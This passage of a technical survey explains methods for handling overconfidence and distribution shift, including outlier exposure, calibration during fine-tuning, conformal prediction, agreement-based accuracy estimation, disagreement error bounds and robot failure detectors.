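| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Training with adversarial noise hardly changed the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise greatly lowered confidence on house numbers but not on classrooms or CIFAR-100, whose images are more like those in CIFAR-10. The benefit also depended on the training data. For a network trained on house numbers, adversarial noise lowered the average confidence on classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15.

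High confidence was still possible far from the data, as the theorem implies. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor made the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident, although the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

#### Real images and a "none of these" class

*Outlier exposure* trains the network to give every class the same probability on real images that belong to none of the classes, rather than on noise. Another option is to add a "none of these" class and use those images as its examples. Neither method guarantees low confidence on inputs far from the training data.

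Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtain such a guarantee by changing how the network calculates the extra class's logit. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features $G(x)$, but theirs, which they call PreLoad, uses the squares of the features:

$$z_{\text{none}}(x) = \sum_j v_j\,G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad v_j > 0.$$

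Suppose there is one feature, $G$, and an ordinary class has the logit $2G$ while the extra class has the logit $0.1G^2$. At $G = 10$, the ordinary class has the larger logit, 20 compared with 10. At $G = 100$, the extra class has the larger logit, 1,000 compared with 200. In a ReLU network, the extra class has the largest logit in almost every direction once the input is far enough from the data.

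Rashid and colleagues compared the methods using 300,000 random images as the unfamiliar training data. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar test images that each method missed, with the threshold set to let 95% of familiar images through. The first two columns are averages over six test sets, two of which contain noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. other images | CIFAR-100 vs. other images | CIFAR-10 vs. noise multiplied by 10,000 |
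|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 | 77.2 | 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7 | 60.2 | 100 |
| Plain "none" class | 5.7 | 27.5 | 20 |
| PreLoad | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0 |

PreLoad beat a plain "none" class only on the extreme inputs, whose values are far outside the valid range for images. The plain class's 20% is an average over five runs with a standard error of 20 points, which is consistent with complete failure in one run and no failures in the other four.

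The extra class can harm calibration on corrupted images of familiar things. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure was the best-calibrated method, and the plain "none" class was among the worst, though it was still better calibrated than ordinary training. This is likely because corrupted images resemble unfamiliar ones, so the extra class takes probability away from the correct class.

The choice of unfamiliar data matters as much as the method. The developer has to remove any images that show the familiar classes, or the network will learn to be less confident in correct predictions. Using night scenes as unfamiliar examples would make a daytime classifier less confident at night, including about the buses it recognises. If someone can label those scenes, ordinary training on them is usually better because it can also improve the predictions.

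### Preserving calibration during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often makes a language model overconfident. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues observed that calibration was best early in training and then got worse, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early model and uses it to limit later confidence. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p),$$

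where $p$ is the current prediction and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far it is from another distribution. The distribution $r$ comes from the early model's features: the more an example's features resemble the average for a class, the more probability $r$ gives to that class.

For a single training example, the loss is lowest when the probability of the correct answer is a weighted average of three targets:

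$$p = \frac{1 + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}} + \beta\,r}{1 + \alpha + \beta}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the target is 0.91 for a question where the early model's values on both measures were 0.7, and 0.997 where both were 0.99. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a target of 1 in both cases. EUA-Cal therefore lowers confidence mainly on questions that were difficult for the early model.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other datasets. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) followed by accuracy in brackets, both as percentages.

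| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5 (92.8) | 1.7 (92.7) |
| SciQ, other science questions | 6.7 (92.4) | 2.5 (92.2) |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 18.3 (79.8) | 9.3 (77.6) |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 (72.1) | 12.5 (73.1) |

EUA-Cal reduced calibration error by about half or more on every set. Accuracy stayed about the same except on ARC-Challenge, where it fell two points. But calibration error was still seven times as high on commonsense questions as on familiar ones. The comparison on new questions included ten other methods but not temperature scaling, a simple adjustment made after training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit that adjustment could have achieved. The comparison also left out any measure of how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, so the results are not evidence that abstention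 would work better.

### Making rare failures forecastable

The methods so far concern errors on individual inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum address a different kind of overconfidence, in which developers test a model on a few thousand inputs and underestimate its worst failure among the billions it will receive in deployment.

An existing forecasting method gives each test input a risk score, such as a measure of how likely the model is to reveal a secret. Suppose one input in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 to the score, so the forecast for the riskiest of a million inputs is 12. The forecast can be far too low if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test lacked.

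Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself so that its highest risk scores in deployment can be forecast accurately. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set, and train the model to reduce the squared error. Because this training could make the model more dangerous when the forecast is high, they use only the parts of the training signal that would lower a risk score.

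In the main test, users tried to make a small language model reveal a password. The new training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk scores reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, but both methods made the worst leak about equally unlikely. The new training had no such advantage in a simulated maze with rare traps, where it reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15.

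In another test, the fit set contained only the mildest kind of prompt, and the deployment set contained the other kinds. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the forecast probability of the worst leak, in orders of magnitude.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of prompt in both sets | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Mild prompts in the fit set, others in deployment | 3.7 | 0.7 |

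The forecasts improved by a similar factor despite the shift, but the model had trained on the same division between mild and other prompts, so the result does not show whether forecasts would hold under an unforeseen shift. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

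Forecasts underestimated the worst case for all 11 language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on new sets of these prompts.

### Penalising uncertainty in a learned simulator

A robot can also learn to avoid situations in which its predictions are unreliable. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a policy learns to maximise a reward using only recorded data. One approach trains a network on the recordings to predict what the robot will sense after each action, then trains the policy inside this learned simulator. The policy may learn movements that work only because the simulator is wrong.

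Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, reduce this danger with a simulator called RWM-U. It makes five predictions at each step, using five output networks on top of a shared one. The variance $u$ between their average predictions measures the simulator's uncertainty, and the policy receives the reward

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u.$$

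The choice of $\lambda$ determines how cautious the policy becomes. In this invented example, the best option for each $\lambda$ is in bold.

| Behaviour | Reward | Uncertainty | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested fast gait | 10 | 7 | **8.6** | 3 | −4 |
| Familiar gait | 7 | 2 | 6.6 | **5** | 3 |
| Standing still | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the robots were unstable and often had collisions, although the policy had earned high rewards in the simulator. With $\lambda = 2$, they stood still or barely moved. With $\lambda = 1$, they walked well.

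On the real ANYmal D, the result also depended on the mixture of recorded data. The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained by trial and error in a conventional simulator scored 0.88.

| Data from a conventional simulator | Data from the real robot | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
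| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

Replacing some of the simulated data with real data helped, but replacing more made the policy much worse. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few falls or other risky movements, while the simulated data had many. Without such examples, the learned simulator cannot accurately predict what leads to a fall. The penalty is supposed to keep the policy away from these movements, but it works only if the five predictions disagree about them. The predictions come from mostly the same network, so they may all be wrong in the same way.

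## Can error rates or coverage be guaranteed after a shift?

None of these training methods guarantees a particular error rate in deployment. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, offers a guarantee, but only under a condition that distribution shifts usually break. It works with any trained model and replaces a single answer with a *prediction set*, such as "36 to 44 metres" or "car or bus". The developer chooses how often the sets should contain the true answer. *Coverage* here means the share of sets that contain it, not the share of inputs that a model answers, as in selective prediction.

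### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, requires labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the developer has 99 of these calibration examples and wants 90% coverage.

1. The developer runs the network on each calibration example and calculates a score that is higher when the correct answer fits the prediction worse. For distances, the score can be the absolute error. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability of the correct class.
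2. The developer sorts the scores and picks a threshold. With $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here that is $0.9\times100$, so the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new input, the program outputs every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 4 metres and the network predicts 40, the output is 36 to 44 metres.

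The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the truth if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the set must include every possible answer.

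This argument does not depend on how good the network is. A bad network makes larger errors, which raise the threshold and widen the sets. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. For example, cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. Correlated frames violate exchangeability, however, if the calibration frames come from old drives and the new frames all come from another drive.

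The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs. With 99 calibration examples and no ties, the threshold's coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

### Average coverage and hard cases

The guarantee also allows low coverage for some kinds of input if coverage is higher for others. For example, a threshold could give 92% coverage on easy cases and 52% on hard ones.

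| Share of hard cases | Calculation | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in calibration | 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% | 90% |
| 50%, after a shift | 0.50 × 92% + 0.50 × 52% | 72% |

Nothing has changed within either group, but the sets now miss the truth almost three times as often.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, note that 90% coverage for every individual input is generally impossible without strong assumptions, unless the sets are so large that they are useless. A more realistic goal is 90% coverage within each of a few groups. If the developer can tell which inputs are hard and has labelled examples of both hard and easy ones, they can set a separate threshold for each group. Like worst-group training, this protects against changes in the groups' proportions but not against changes within a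 group.

Researchers have proposed several repairs for shifts, each of which needs some extra information.

| Repair | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Accurate importance weights | Average coverage after a covariate shift |
| Online adjustment | The outcome of each prediction before the next one | The share of misses in the long run |
| Auditing | Labelled examples from the new setting | Average coverage in that setting, or coverage within groups that a second model defines |

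### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble deployment. If $w$ is the importance weight, calibration example $i$ gets the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The new input's own share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

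Suppose five of the 99 calibration examples are hard, and half of all cases in deployment will be. Each easy case has a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. For a new hard input, the share at infinity is

$$\frac{10}{94\times0.53 + 5\times10 + 10} \approx 9\%.$$

The other 91% is on the calibration scores, so the threshold is finite but at or near the highest score. If only three of the 99 calibration examples were hard, the share at infinity would be 11%, and the set would include every possible answer. So when relevant data are scarce, the method gives uninformative sets instead of narrow sets that are often wrong.

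Tibshirani and colleagues proved that coverage is at least 90% if the shift is a pure covariate shift, the weights are correct up to a constant factor, and every kind of input in deployment can also occur in the calibration data. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression to predict the noise level from five inputs. To create a shift, they resampled the test data so that some values of two inputs became more common. The table gives average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data.

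| Test data | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Exact weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits when weighting was used to correct for the shift than when there was no shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. To estimate the weights, the researchers trained two classifiers to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones. If a classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being a shifted one, the input's weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. This was an easy test of estimated weights, since each input had only five features and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form. Weights are harder to estimate for images, which have thousands of features, and errors in the weights can invalidate the guarantee.

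*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift. The standard method also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a harder case, *feedback covariate shift*, in which this assumption fails. This can happen when a model's predictions determine which inputs it receives next, as with a robot.

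### Adjusting the threshold online

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't estimate the shift at all. Their method widens the sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. It replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the threshold formula with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

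where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target miss rate of $\alpha = 0.1$ and the step size they used, $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes:

1. After $T$ predictions, $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_t(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$.
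2. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every answer, so the next prediction cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and the opposite happens. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
3. This limits the sum in step 1, and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

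With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The bound keeps the miss rate within about 1.8 percentage points of 10% after 10,000 predictions, but within about 18 points after 1,000, which is a weak guarantee.

The result holds for any sequence of data, including concept shifts. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee, because it concerns only the average over the whole sequence. A useless method that outputs every possible answer nine times out of ten, and no answer otherwise, would also have a long-run miss rate of 10%. The adjustment also takes time. Lowering $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.01 requires at least 20 misses, each of which could be dangerous if the predictions control a car. A larger step size speeds this up but makes the width of the sets fluctuate more.

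Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock prices and election results. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. The adaptive method did well on all 12, including the four they featured because a fixed $\alpha$ had clearly failed on them, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For the 2020 US presidential election, they predicted votes in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage with a fixed $\alpha$ dropped sharply at changes of time zone, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed close to 90%.

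Coverage also depended on the choice of score. When the researchers stopped dividing the stock errors by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, even with the adaptive method. The method requires each outcome before the next prediction. Delayed outcomes are common in hospitals, and Gibbs and Candès leave them as an open problem.

### Audited conformal prediction

If a developer has labelled examples from the new setting, ordinary conformal prediction can use them for calibration and again guarantee average coverage. Coverage can still be low on hard cases. To address this, Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the *audit model*, on half of the new examples to predict whether the old model's answer is right. They use the other half for calibration.

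In one version, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence in its top answer. This version guarantees only average coverage. A second, grouped version uses the audit model's estimates to divide the inputs into overlapping groups, such as those whose answers have an estimated chance of at most 70% of being right. It guarantees 90% coverage in each group.

The audit model can put inputs into the wrong groups, so coverage for the cases that are truly hard may be lower. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is at least

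$$1-\alpha-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,m}{s},$$

where $s$ is the share of inputs that are truly hard and $m$ is the share of all inputs that the audit model misplaces. If 20% of inputs are hard and the audit model misplaces 2%, the guaranteed coverage for hard cases is $0.9 - 1.1\times0.02/0.2 = 79\%$.

The main simulation had five classes, and a tenth of the new data had become harder to label. Hard cases are those where the old model has at most a 50% chance of being right. The table gives results with 2,000 labelled examples from the new setting.

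| Method | Coverage, all cases | Coverage, hard cases | Labels per set, hard cases | Labels per set, easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 46% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Retrained model | 90% | 70% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Audited, average guarantee | 90% | 87% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Audited, grouped | 92% | 93% | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The audited sets for hard cases contain nearly all five labels, so they rule out few possible answers, but they do show that the answer is uncertain. If all five labels were equally likely, any method would need an average of 4.5 labels per set for 90% coverage. The grouped version also gives some protection against later changes in the mixture. If half of all cases became hard and coverage within each group stayed the same, the standard method's average coverage would fall to 73%, but the grouped version's would stay at about 92%.

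With only 200 labelled examples, the audited versions covered between 56% and 74% of hard cases. Retraining covered 81%, but its prediction sets averaged 3.8 labels for both easy and hard cases.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Labels from a new setting can be expensive, so researchers have also tried to estimate a model's accuracy there without any. One approach uses a regularity that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found across more than 3,000 models. When they plotted each model's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy before, the points often fell almost exactly on a line:

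$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before}) + b.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the relation straighter. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs, 99.0% for foggy CIFAR-10 images and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the type of model, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but rarely off it.

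A line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it can fit very well across models that range from poor to excellent without ranking models that are almost tied. It therefore need not conflict with the evidence on underspecification, where accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies of ResNet-50 would do better on corrupted ones. Those copies all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

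The linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift also does not hold for some shifts. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting tumours, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used for training had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds do not explain it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation. For photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

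### Agreement between models

Fitting the accuracy line requires labels from after the shift, which the developer lacks. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the agreement line and apply it to a model's known accuracy before the shift to estimate its accuracy afterward.

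For foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and the agreement line had 0.870 and −0.239. They give nearly the same predictions:

| Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy in fog, from the accuracy line | Estimate from the agreement line |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 69% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 95% | 87% | 88% |

Baek and colleagues compared a refined version of this method with one based on confidence. The confidence method sets a threshold so that the share of familiar inputs with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. It then estimates accuracy on new inputs as the share with confidence above the same threshold. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points and the share of variance that the agreement line explains ($R^2$).

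| Shift | $R^2$ of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Newer ImageNet-style photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newer set like CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

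A low $R^2$ gives some warning that the estimate is unreliable, and computing it requires no labels. For the tissue slides and wildlife cameras, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line closely. But a high $R^2$ does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but the line's slope differed from that of the accuracy line, and the estimates were off by about four points.

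The method needs several networks, although saved versions from a single training run work almost as well. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the slopes and intercepts of the two lines do not match, and it is unclear why they match for neural networks. Networks can also agree on wrong answers.

### Error bounds from disagreement

An upper limit on the error after a shift can be more useful than an estimate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), Rosenfeld and Garg obtain one by training a second network, the *critic*, to agree with the model on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

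$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{disagreement on new inputs} - \text{disagreement on familiar inputs}.$$

If $h$ is the model and $y^*$ gives the correct labels, then disagreement with $y^*$ is simply error. The error on new inputs therefore equals the error on familiar inputs plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. This last term is unknown, but if it is no larger than the critic's discrepancy, then

$$\text{error on new inputs} \le \text{error on familiar inputs} + \Delta(h,\text{critic}).$$

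For example, suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 6% of familiar inputs and 26% of new ones. The discrepancy is 20 points. Adding this to the 5% error limits the error on new inputs to 25%, plus a correction for the limited number of examples. The corrected limit should hold with a chosen probability $1-\delta$.

The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to maximise the discrepancy, while the correct labels do not depend on the model. But the critic must also be able to disagree with the model where the model is wrong. In the experiments, the critic was only a linear layer on top of the model's frozen weights, so it cannot separate inputs that the model represents identically, and neither can a distance between features.

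#### A flaw in training the critic

Gradient descent cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so researchers minimise a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, minimising the losses used in earlier work can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The critic's discrepancy is then too small, so the error limit can be too low.

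Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's logit for the model's answer with the *average* of its other logits. But the critic disagrees as soon as *one* other logit is higher. The new loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for the model's answer. The difference is visible with three classes, where the model's answer is the first:

| Critic's logits | Does the critic disagree? | Old loss | New loss |
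|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −3 | Yes | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | No | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The old loss is supposed to reward disagreement with the model, but it is lower for the critic that agrees. The new loss is lower for the critic that disagrees.

In tests on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the largest discrepancy almost 80% of the time. It also improved a test for harmful shifts, which checks whether a critic can disagree with the model unusually often on new data. With only ten patients from a shifted heart disease dataset, the test's AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.908. The correction makes the error limits more reliable, but for small values of $\delta$, the true error still exceeded the limit more often than it should have.

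### Two worlds with the same inputs

No method can avoid assumptions entirely unless it has labels from the new setting. Suppose a classifier has learned only from daytime images. At night it receives 1,000 images of dark shapes and labels every one "pedestrian". In world A, all of them are pedestrians. In world B, all of them are shadows. The daytime images, their labels and the unlabelled night images are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must give the same output in both. This has three consequences:

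- The classifier's accuracy at night is 100% in world A and 0% in world B, so any estimate is off by at least 50 points in one of them.
- An upper limit on the error that holds in both worlds must be 100%.
- Prediction sets with 90% coverage in both worlds must include "pedestrian" for at least 90% of the images and "shadow" for at least 90%. At least 80% of the sets must therefore contain both labels.

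The correct label for each image never changes, so both worlds involve covariate shift without concept shift. Assuming covariate shift is therefore not enough to guarantee an error rate. Importance weights are undefined without night images in the training data, and networks agree with each other equally often in both worlds, so their agreement can't distinguish the two. A critic that can relabel all the night images gives an upper bound of 100% on the error, which is correct but useless, while a critic that can't gives a smaller upper bound that is wrong in world B.

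A single labelled night image would show which of the two worlds is real. Real shifts are less extreme, but a modest number of labels can still replace a strong assumption. If a model's accuracy is about 80%, a random sample of 35 independent labelled examples estimates it about as precisely as the agreement method did for the tissue slides. It would take about 500 examples to match the method's precision for fog. With 99 labelled night images, a developer could set a new conformal threshold that guarantees 90% average coverage at night, even if the model performs badly there.

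## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

Developers use *failure detectors* to tell whether a particular attempt is going wrong, which a guarantee about average coverage does not show. A detector repeatedly calculates a score during a *rollout* (one complete attempt at a task) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, retry or ask for help. The alarm has to come early enough for this to work, and it should rarely interrupt rollouts that would have succeeded.

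### How often is an alarm right?

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose 5% of rollouts fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes. In 1,000 rollouts, this gives:

| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the successes, Bayes' rule gives

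$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For 90% of alarms to be right in this example, the detector could flag only about 0.5% of successes. If half of all rollouts failed, 90% of the original detector's alarms would be right. Researchers often test detectors on data with many failures, so the share of correct alarms in their tests can be much higher than it would be with a reliable robot. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common failures are.

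A detector also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks a rollout 100 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 9.5% of successful rollouts. Developers therefore often set the threshold using the highest score in each successful rollout.

### Learning from failed attempts

A detector can learn what failure looks like from recorded examples. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models that uses the features in the policy's last layer. In one version, a small network $g$ converts the features $e_\tau$ at each moment into a number, a function $\sigma$ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

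$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Training pushes the scores up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. It requires only a label for whether each rollout failed, not when the mistake happened. Since the score can only rise, the alarm threshold changes with time. A form of conformal prediction sets the threshold using successful rollouts, so that the detector should flag at most a chosen share of successful rollouts.

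A detector that needed failures from every new task would be of little use to a general-purpose robot, so the researchers tested theirs on tasks left out of training. The table gives AUROC on these unseen tasks. The second method compares the features with stored ones from successful and failed rollouts. The last column gives the best result from a competing method in each row.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE | Distance to stored features | Best competitor |
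|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.747 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.739 | |

SAFE had the highest average, but most of its lead came from SimplerEnv, a simulator in which only one of four tasks per robot was unseen. Another method did better in two of the three LIBERO comparisons. The best methods in those two comparisons must sample several plans at each step, which slows the robot down, whereas SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

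The researchers also tested SAFE on a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. It again had the highest average AUROC when they held out three tasks at a time. But collecting 390 failures takes a lot of work, and some failures would damage the robot or its surroundings.

### Detecting failures without failure data

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores that require no failed rollouts. One checks whether the policy's features are unusual, and the other whether the policy keeps changing its plan.

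The first score uses the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's features and their training average. The policy plans a sequence of future actions and has separate features $f_j$ for each position $j$ in the plan. From the training data, the developer calculates an average $\mu_j$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ for each position. The score is the largest squared distance:

$$F_t = \max_j\,(f_j-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}(f_j-\mu_j).$$

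These policies create a plan from random noise, and the noise also affects the features. Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time, so that changes in the score reflect what the robot observes.

The second score compares successive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so the rest of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. With $m$ overlapping positions $a_{i,d}$ of the gripper in each of three directions $d$, the score is

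$$C_t = \frac13\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|a^{\text{old}}_{i,d}-a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\big|\right).$$

Here $v_d$ is the distance between the smallest and largest positions in the overlapping part of the new plan, with a minimum value so that the score does not explode when the robot is nearly still. Dividing by it makes a disagreement count for more during slow, precise movements. These invented examples use one direction:

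| Movement | Old plan (cm) | New plan (cm) | Average gap | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, plans agree | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 11, 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow, plans differ | 10, 11, 12 | 12, 13, 14 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast, plans differ | 10, 20, 30 | 12, 22, 32 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

A robot may change its plan once for a good reason, so the detector smooths this score by adding 90% of its previous smoothed value to 10% of the new raw score. The smoothing also causes a delay, so if the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to pass 0.5. The detector raises an alarm if either the feature distance or the smoothed plan disagreement passes its own threshold.

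#### Six tasks on real robots

Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy on each task. Blocks and Stack T require precision, Kitchen and Drawer have many stages, Cups allows several valid approaches, and Mixer requires the robot to follow an instruction. The table gives results for π0.5, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over different levels of sensitivity. The last column gives the best result from three slower methods on each task.

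| Task | Feature distance | Plan disagreement | Combined | Best slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
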